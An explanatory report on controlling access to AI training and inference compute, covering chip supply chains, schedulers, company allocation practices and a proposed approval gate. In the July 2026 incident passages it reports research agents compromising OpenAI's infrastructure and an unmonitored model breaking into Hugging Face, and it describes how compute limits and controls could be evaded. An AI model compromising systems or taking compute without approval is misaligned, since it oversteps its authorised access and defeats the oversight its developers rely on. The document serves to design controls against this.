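# Internal and external controls over access to AI training and inference compute

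## What is AI compute, and who controls access to it?

Compute, short for computing power, is the processing capacity used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and the most capable systems need a great deal of it. Whoever makes, owns or allocates those chips can therefore influence which systems exist and who can use them. An AI company can limit how much compute is available to its own teams, employees and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Governments and suppliers can limit the company's access through chip sales, cloud accounts and data centres.

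### Chips, clusters and data centres

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, huge collections of numbers (parameters) that a computer combines with its input by multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP). Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to render images, perform vast numbers of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, an older GPU that analysts still use as a unit for measuring compute, performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second. Nvidia advertises nearly twice that, 1,979 trillion, but this figure assumes that the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses a peak of 989 trillion for ordinary training.

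Engineers wire thousands of these chips together into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling. Colossus 1 in Memphis holds over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and has a capacity of more than 300 megawatts, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million.

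Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. In training, they feed a model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and adjust its parameters until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to work for hours as an agent. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

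Training and inference overlap in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection ran a first phase of training on 6,144 chips, and later about four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. For every chip that updated Beam's parameters, four or five ran the model to produce attempts. All the chip time in this phase counts as training compute because its purpose was to change the model, but most of the chips were doing inference.

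### How much compute a model takes

Two rules of thumb cover most estimates:

- Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference: FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The estimates of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for inference and 6 for training come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also requires working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP.

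Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, so *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts active parameters in both formulas. It also adds a term for attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. Reflection left that term out for Beam's first phase, where it came to about 2% of the total.

The training rule matches official practice. In an example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, reported by PPC Land, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure the rule gives. For Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using Beam's total of 501.3 billion parameters instead would overstate the compute about twentyfold. Reflection ran 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 ×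 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 21.9 days. About 77% of that time went into training steps kept in the final model, at an average of 18% of peak speed. Multiplying these hardware figures gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the rule's estimate.

A much larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need roughly 29,000 H100 chips for a hundred days at 40% utilisation (40% of peak speed). Regulation has used 10²⁶ FLOP as a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. At 40% utilisation, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds in a hundred days.

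Utilisation is the uncertain number in that calculation. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming above 40%. Many jobs fall well short of that. The 608 training jobs in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* averaged 25%, and at that rate the same run would need about 46,000 chips. Newer hardware would reduce the number, to about 13,000 with Reflection's chips at 40% utilisation.

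Inference takes little compute on a small scale. Generating one million tokens with Beam takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about two minutes at 40% utilisation. Memory is the binding limit, because Beam fills about 500 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so each copy needs at least seven of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving the public takes much more compute. The two formulas imply that total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

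### From the chip designer to the job

Compute passes through many hands before anyone submits a job, and at each stage somebody can refuse.

| Stage | Who can say no | What they can withhold | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Sales, or sales without conditions | External |
| Manufacture | TSMC, its equipment suppliers, memory makers | Production and delivery | External |
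| Export | Exporters and the governments that license them | Shipment to a country or buyer | External |
| Data centre | The owner of the site and its chips | Space, power, machines | External |
| Cloud service | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | An account, or continued service | External |
| AI company | Executives and research managers | A project's approval or compute budget | Internal |
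| Scheduler | The staff who set its rules | A place in the queue | Internal |
| Job | The employee who would submit it | Their own work | Internal |

Internal controls are limits on compute that an organisation places on its own staff, teams and AI agents, while external controls are limits that a government or supplier places on the organisation. The table fits a company that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Google, by contrast, designs chips, owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute and runs an AI developer, Google DeepMind. If Google refuses chips to DeepMind, the control is internal, but if it refuses them to Anthropic, which rents chips from Google, the control is external.

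Such refusals have happened several times. In October 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped shipments to a client after finding a chip it had supplied in a product from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that sources identified the client as Sophgo. Within weeks, the US Department of Commerce ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers advanced chips of the kind used for AI, according to an unnamed source cited by Freifeld and Potkin for Reuters.

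A chip designer may also be able to limit which customers cloud providers serve. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays a Wall Street Journal report from August 2026 that Nvidia told some cloud providers in a partnership programme to lease only to customers Nvidia approved. Some partners reportedly resented the interference, and people inside Nvidia reportedly worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme.

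Data centre owners also have leverage over access to compute. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. It was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). The lease's length may matter more. Musk later described a base term of 180 days, after which the lease could be cancelled with 90 days' notice (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). Those terms would let SpaceX take back the compute without proving harm.

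Inside an AI company, the last control on access to chips is usually the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Slurm and Kubernetes are common choices. Reflection built its own on Kubernetes, with quotas and a strict ranking of all jobs. Each job specifies how many machines it needs, how they must be grouped, and how healthy they must be. The scheduler fills requests in rank order and interrupts or moves lower-ranked jobs to make room. It can therefore already refuse a job, but Reflection uses it to keep expensive chips busy on the right work, and none of those job settings concerns whether a run is dangerous. An approval gate would add that check, with a rule that a job above a set size or risk cannot get compute until named people have approved it.

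Employees can also refuse to do the work. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its staff protested.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue, for four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than the other main inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and their own summary of the work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), calls suspicion of industry bias healthy. But their argument rests mostly on physical and market facts that outsiders can check.

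Large clusters are **detectable** because they need industrial buildings and conspicuous amounts of electricity. The 29,000 H100s in the example above would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling, at the 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server that Sastry and colleagues cite. An owner could still hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its users are running. The operator has to monitor and report that, which reduces customers' privacy to some extent.

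Compute is **excludable**. Two users cannot have the same chip's time at once, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect anyone else. Data and algorithms are not excludable once published, because copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models can also leak and be copied.

**Quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team so directly.

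The production and ownership of AI chips are both concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory the chips use, and all three had effectively sold out in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

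Two of the four properties also hold fully inside a company. Compute there is excludable, since administrators can deny or stop any job that goes through the scheduler. It is also quantifiable without relying on the user's word. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* compared activity readings from the chips with what the training software reported, for jobs by 26 users on one commercial cluster. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points of utilisation on average, and by less than five for jobs on 768 chips or more. The chip readings therefore work best for large jobs, which matter most here.

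Detectability applies only partly inside a company. A company knows where its chips are and which account is using them, but it can't use power bills or satellite images to pick out one job among thousands. Size is also a weaker signal than it seems, because the 29,000-chip run would occupy under 2% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. Supply chain concentration has no direct counterpart inside a company, but managers can create something similar by sending every job through one scheduler. This is harder when the company rents clusters from several providers.

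### Five routes to dangerous or unauthorised AI

The people who could refuse differ with the way a project gets its compute.

1. **An employee or AI agent uses the company's compute without approval.** The refusal has to come from inside. To the cloud provider, this is a paying customer using machines it has already rented.
2. **The company's leaders approve a dangerous project.** The people with the power to refuse are the ones who want the project to go ahead. That leaves reluctant staff, suppliers and governments.
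3. **An outsider rents compute, perhaps to run a stolen model.** A thief who copies a model's parameters skips the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run it. The cloud provider is the main obstacle.
4. **A barred company or state obtains chips.** It may buy through intermediaries or smuggle them. Designers, factories, exporters and governments can refuse, if they know who the real buyer is.
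5. **Someone does harmful work that needs little compute.** AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. That is about 29 H100s for 100 days, by the same arithmetic as before. An order that small would give a supplier little reason to ask questions, and Heim and colleagues warn that limits strict enough to catch dangerous models of this size would also catch harmless ones.

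## How do AI companies decide who gets compute?

AI companies ration compute because their staff and customers want more of it than the companies have. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects the shortage to last. "There just is not going to be enough compute in the world," he told a conference in June 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Managers divide a company's chips among products, research teams and projects, and scheduling software applies their decisions to each job.

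### Quotas, priorities and pre-emption

The engineers who run a cluster usually give each team a quota, which is the number of chips it can use at once. If a job would take the team over its quota, Slurm, a job scheduler, normally keeps the job waiting until enough of the team's other jobs finish. The engineers can also set Slurm to reject such jobs.

Priorities determine the order of the queue. Slurm can calculate a job's priority as a weighted sum of several numbers, including how long the job has waited, how many chips it needs and what class of work it belongs to. Another number in the sum reflects whether the team has recently had its fair share of the cluster. One formula for it is:

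F = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the share of the cluster that managers have given the team, and U is the share it has used recently. A team with a 20% share that has used 20% scores 0.5. If it has used 40%, it scores 0.25 and its jobs drop down the queue. If it has used nothing, it scores 1. The engineers choose the weights, so they can give fairness a lot of weight or always put one class of work first.

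Interrupting lower-ranked jobs, as Reflection's scheduler does, is called pre-emption. Suppose managers have given 6,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips to team A and 4,000 to team B. Team B is using only 1,000, so the scheduler lends the other 3,000 to team A. When team B submits a 3,000-chip job, the scheduler stops enough of team A's jobs to free those chips and returns them to the queue. Each stopped job can later resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. If the jobs save every hour, team A loses at most 3,000 chip-hours of work.

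Managers decide how to divide the compute, and engineers enter those shares in the scheduler's settings. The scheduler records a job's purpose only if the company requires staff to supply it.

### Google: from an internal market to Gemini

Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs at the time, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Two former employees, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system in a May 2026 Bloomberg report, which The Star ran as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*.

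In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. ChatGPT had appeared the year before, and Google was now investing heavily in large language models, which need far more compute than most earlier research. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that compute now goes mostly to high-priority projects, such as improving Google's main model, Gemini. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but Dai said that supply gets tight whenever the company is training a large model. Researchers who want extra compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might be used in the next Gemini.

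Researchers can also lose compute they were promised. In 2024, according to Dai, a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work as a result. Dai later left because he didn't expect to get enough compute to improve how models understand images. Ioannis Antonoglou, who thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training, left to co-found Reflection, the company behind Beam. Google also uses compute to keep people. It offered Goldie more if she stayed, but she left to found a startup, where she no longer has to "ask like 10 layers above me for permission".

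These critics now run companies that compete with Google for staff, so they have some reason to stress its bureaucracy. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has confirmed much of their account. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he called the company "really acutely constrained" and said he spends an hour a week on allocation, with figures showing how much compute each project and team is using. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, also needs a share of the chips.

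Google's cloud customers compete with its own researchers for the same hardware. Google has promised Anthropic five gigawatts of capacity over five years and access to up to a million of its latest chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. Pichai said on the podcast that anything Google commits to a customer is "sacrosanct" because it is under contract. Google plans for both its cloud business and its own needs, but its researchers have no contract to enforce if capacity falls short.

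Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of today's customers and users against long-term research. Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind gets what it needs to build leading models, since the rest of the company depends on those models.

### OpenAI: research against products

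At OpenAI, senior leaders first split compute between research and products. The heads of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips as needs change. Brockman described this arrangement in an interview that Business Insider reported.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its research compute budget every quarter at the time. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute beyond their team's budget. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals to at least one team. Other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

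Leaders can also move compute between research and products at short notice. When an image-generation feature went viral in March 2025, OpenAI didn't have enough chips to serve it. "We made some very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research," Brockman said in a company video, calling this "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* presents the video as partly an argument for spending more on data centres. Brockman did have that motive, though the admission also reflects poorly on the company's planning.

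Commercial pressure on these choices has probably grown since then. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan around six months rather than two years. He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for staying at the frontier of reasoning models. The reported memo is about projects in general, but if managers apply the same test to compute, safety research that brings in no revenue will also need an exception.

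### The 20% pledge

OpenAI tried to protect some safety research by committing compute to it in advance. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that, over the following four years, it would devote to the problem 20% of "the compute we’ve secured to date".

That wording left several things unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem. It called the new team its "chief basic research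 bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and it didn't say whether their work would count towards the 20%.

By any of these readings, the team seems to have received little compute. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn that its budget never came close to 20% and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. The team published one set of experiments, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

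The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. One said it had existed from the start. Five others said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted for the firing and never returned to work. The sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

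Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the team's other leader, Jan Leike, made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is good evidence that the team got far less than it expected. It doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on alignment across the whole company, and OpenAI published no figures that would.

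OpenAI disbanded the team that month and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Altman and Brockman said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company, a broader category than the original one. OpenAI has since granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. When it announced the grant, it said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs a lot of compute. Outside funding therefore can't easily replace the internal share.

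The team had to ask for compute again every three months, and the executives it asked were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research. A firmer pledge would have specified how many chip-hours the team would get each quarter and which projects could use them. Engineers could then have set this up in the scheduler as a reserved quota, with the right to pre-empt other work, and the scheduler's logs would have shown whether the team got it.

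### DeepSeek: chips without approval

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described a much looser system. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that anyone with an idea could use the chips in its training cluster "anytime without approval". He also said that managers allocate resources from the top once an idea shows promise, according to *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's translation of the interview.

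One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions began this way. A young researcher thought of an alternative to the usual attention mechanism, and the company formed a team that spent months making it work. The new design uses 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual one. A rule requiring approval for every experiment might have discouraged the researcher from trying.

Two years later the arrangement seemed similar. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek tries to limit mandatory tasks to half of employees' working time. Employees choose their own projects for the other half, and the company supports these if compute is available. Both accounts come from Liang, who was promoting his company's culture, so practice may be stricter. Even by his account, managers get involved when an idea needs a lot of compute.

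### What a safety check could reuse

In most of these refusals, executives were choosing between products, customers and lines of research, and danger was not a factor. But a company that can pause projects for a quarter to train a bigger model can also pause a project for safety reasons, and already has most of the tools to do so.

OpenAI's flex request is probably the closest process to an approval gate. A researcher asks for more compute than the budget allows, and an identifiable executive decides. A safety check could add questions about the run's intended output and safeguards, and give someone other than the research head a veto. The scheduler could then enforce the decision by giving unapproved projects a quota of zero. If the approver later changed their mind, engineers could stop the run and keep its checkpoint, so stopping it by mistake would delay the project but lose little finished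 work.

Other parts of the system would also need to change. A low priority only delays a job, which may still run at night or when demand falls, so a job refused on safety grounds has to be blocked. Quotas limit how much compute a team uses, but not what the team uses it for. Colleagues can also easily combine small personal allowances into a larger one, as they did with pooled credits at Google Brain. If approval depends on the amount of compute, the company would have to total it by project as well as by person.

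AI agents make that record more important. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. At that pace, approving projects would be more practical than reviewing every job by hand, which would be slow. Each agent's jobs would then have to be labelled with an approved project and a responsible person. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. At Google, Pichai said he was looking forward to having AI help with allocation, so a model's advice could eventually inform decisions about other models' compute.

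OpenAI has restricted compute for safety reasons. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it with tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, early evidence suggested that one of these models, Astra, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's safety policy classes as critical. OpenAI then required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments.

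Over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in those jobs, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also heard from researchers who had found other uses for the chips.

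The restriction therefore reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI, at least for that week, but it barely reduced reinforcement learning overall. That may be fine if the danger comes from one model. If the aim is to slow research more broadly, managers also have to decide what to do with the freed chips. They could leave the chips idle, at great expense, or reserve them for safety work. OpenAI did something like the second between July 20 and August 6, when most of the compute in its Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

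## How would an approval gate for compute work?

A scheduler normally runs any job that fits the team's quota. An approval gate would hold large or risky jobs until they are approved. None of the company safety policies discussed below contains a complete gate, but engineers could build one from common computer security methods.

A hypothetical team wants to use reinforcement learning to make its company's best model better at finding software security flaws. It asks for 500 H100s for two weeks. The job will take 168,000 chip-hours, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

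### What the team declares

The team files a request that gives the job's purpose, the starting model, the expected FLOP, the data, and any tools the model can use. Reviewers judge the purpose and can later hold the team to it. The starting model matters because most of the finished model's abilities will come from it. The FLOP figure becomes the job's budget. The data shows what the model is likely to learn, and a collection of working attack code should worry a reviewer more than a list of patched vulnerabilities. Tools matter because a mistake by a model that can run code and reach the internet can do damage well beyond the cluster.

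A named employee takes responsibility for the request, even if an AI agent drafted it. Otherwise a reviewer with doubts would have nobody to question, and an agent could apply for compute on its own behalf.

### Sorting by size and risk

Reviewers can't read every request, so software sorts them first. A simple version could look like this:

| | Adds less than 10²³ FLOP | Adds 10²³ FLOP or more |
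|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary data, no internet access | Automatic approval | Two approvers |
| One of the company's strongest models, hazardous data or internet access | Two approvers | Two approvers and senior leaders |

The 10²³ limit is only an illustration, but it would let small experiments on weaker models proceed without review. The hypothetical job is both large and risky, so it would go to senior leaders for approval.

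Sorting jobs by size alone would miss some important ones. Training Beam on another 10 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 delivers in an hour at 40% utilisation. A run that small can still change a model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

OpenAI already sorts some of its research by risk. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires the strictest security for work involving Astra or specialised cyber models, and for all other cyber-related work. But sorting by risk depends on judging each model correctly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company had underestimated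 it. A safer rule would put each new model in the same risk group as the strongest tested one until testers have examined it.

### Two approvers and a signed permission

At least two people have to approve the job, so that one person's mistake or stolen password isn't enough to start it. At least one must come from outside the requesting team, because the team's members share its deadlines and want the run to happen. The outsider should also report to a different executive, because a shared boss can put pressure on both approvers.

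Each approver then digitally signs a short record of the starting model, data, tools, chip-hours and expiry date they approved. The approver's computer calculates the signature from the record and a secret key. The scheduler uses the matching public key to check that the approver signed exactly that record. If somebody changes 168,000 chip-hours to 1,680,000 in the signed record, the check fails.

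Before starting the job, the scheduler checks both signatures and compares the record with what the team has submitted. It identifies the model and data by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, rather than by filenames, which anyone can change. It also deducts the compute used from the approved total so that the team can't exceed it by submitting the same permission repeatedly.

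An "approved" box in a database would be easier to build, but any administrator with access to the database could tick it. Signatures prevent that as long as the approvers keep their keys safe. An administrator who can replace the scheduler's software could still remove the check, so changes to that software need a second person's approval too.

### Adding up related jobs

A limit on each job is easy to avoid. Suppose the limit is 10²³ FLOP, and a team trains a model with 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP, saves it, and starts another job of the same size from the saved copy. After twenty such jobs, the team has used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sixteen times the limit, without needing approval for any of them. The team may not be trying to evade the rule, since researchers often train a model in stages.

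The scheduler therefore has to keep a running total for each model:

new total = total inherited from the starting model + FLOP of this job

In the example, the second job would bring the total to 1.6 × 10²³ and trigger a review. If the reviewers approve a budget of 1.6 × 10²⁴ for the whole series, the other eighteen jobs can run without further meetings.

The total should count only compute added since the last approval. Beam's first phase of training alone used about 33 times the limit, so if that compute counted, even a five-minute experiment on Beam would need a review. The starting model's strength already affects how the software sorts the request.

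Totals by model would still miss the combined compute of twenty jobs that start from the same copy and run side by side. Each resulting model has only 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP of new training, but the team can keep the best one or average the parameters of several. The company therefore also needs a total for each project. If a team combines two models, the new model's total includes the jobs behind both, with shared jobs counted once.

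Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) is harder to trace. The new model may start from random parameters and have no recorded parent, even though it has learned much of what the stronger model can do. Requesters should state on the form which models produced the training data, and the project's total should include the compute used to generate that data.

Teams might also name the wrong starting model, by mistake or on purpose. The storage system can prevent this by releasing a saved model only to a job whose permission names it, and by automatically recording the parent of every new model. These records have to cover every cluster the company uses, including clusters rented from different cloud providers.

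### Metering, renewal and the log

While the job runs, the scheduler measures what it uses. Chip-hours are easy to count, but the amount of training they deliver depends on utilisation. If the team in the example improves its software and reaches 50% utilisation, the same 168,000 chip-hours deliver 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter more than the reviewers approved. Activity readings from the chips would reveal the difference. In the cluster study described earlier, those readings were off by 6.2 percentage points on average. An error of that size is about 15% of the total for a job at 40% utilisation, so the budget needs some margin. The scheduler also has to count the chips that run the model during reinforcement learning, which were the large majority in Beam's case.

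When a job uses up its compute budget, the scheduler saves a checkpoint and stops it. The team has to apply again, and by then reviewers can test the partly trained model instead of relying on a forecast. New data, tools or a different starting model also require renewed approval, and the scheduler can detect these changes because they no longer match the signed record. It can't detect a change of purpose when the inputs stay the same, so someone has to compare at least a sample of finished models with the original requests.

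Every request goes into a log that requesters can't edit. The log records who asked, who approved or refused, their reasons, and how much compute the job used. It includes refusals because a team refused by one pair of approvers may try another. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Auditors keep a separate copy in case somebody rewrites the whole log.

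OpenAI has built part of such a gate. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, when a job needs to stop, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns.

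An approval gate would refuse a job unless somebody had approved it, whereas Control Room lets a job continue unless somebody has stopped it. OpenAI could probably use the same check for both. But the check wouldn't catch the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text without any requests for output, so the scheduler would have to control those jobs.

### What company policies require

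Most safety policies apply to models rather than compute jobs. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared three policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant. The officer and the chief executive also approve Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and any development plans that depend on them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the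 risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

The two-week job in the example could start and finish between two Risk Reports. It would need approval beforehand only if Anthropic treated it as a relevant development decision. Anthropic can also use a model internally before publishing an analysis of it. Once Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish its analysis.

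No approval in Anthropic's policy depends on an amount of compute. The 2024 version did require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it may also pause in others.

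Anthropic's plans for record-keeping come closer to an approval gate. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer have internal controls that even its chief executive would find hard to bypass.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" dangerous capabilities. For models with "Critical" ones, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations. Its recommendations on deployment go to the company's leadership, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)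 reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI then went further in its September 28, 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use.

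*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes an approval procedure for training runs. The training team makes a safety case, explaining how it will align, contain and monitor the model. A colleague then looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

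OpenAI's guidelines are the closest published match to an approval gate. They include prior review, independent criticism and tamper-proof records, and the research leaders can't outvote the head of safety. But the guidelines apply to a type of training rather than an amount of compute, so OpenAI still has to decide which runs count as "frontier". OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, and the three named reviewers all work for the company.

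Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 required a safety case before the public release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also required one before large-scale internal use. Company governance bodies judged the safety case. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left release decisions to senior leaders and committed the company to stopping development if a model reached a critical risk level that Meta couldn't reduce. Both frameworks predate the incidents of summer 2026.

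| Policy | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | Who decides | Does an amount of compute trigger approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Approval of "relevant" decisions | Approval of "relevant" decisions | Approval of "relevant" decisions | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive for Risk Reports | No |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Safeguards during development if Critical | Safeguards if Critical | Safeguards if High or Critical | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | No |
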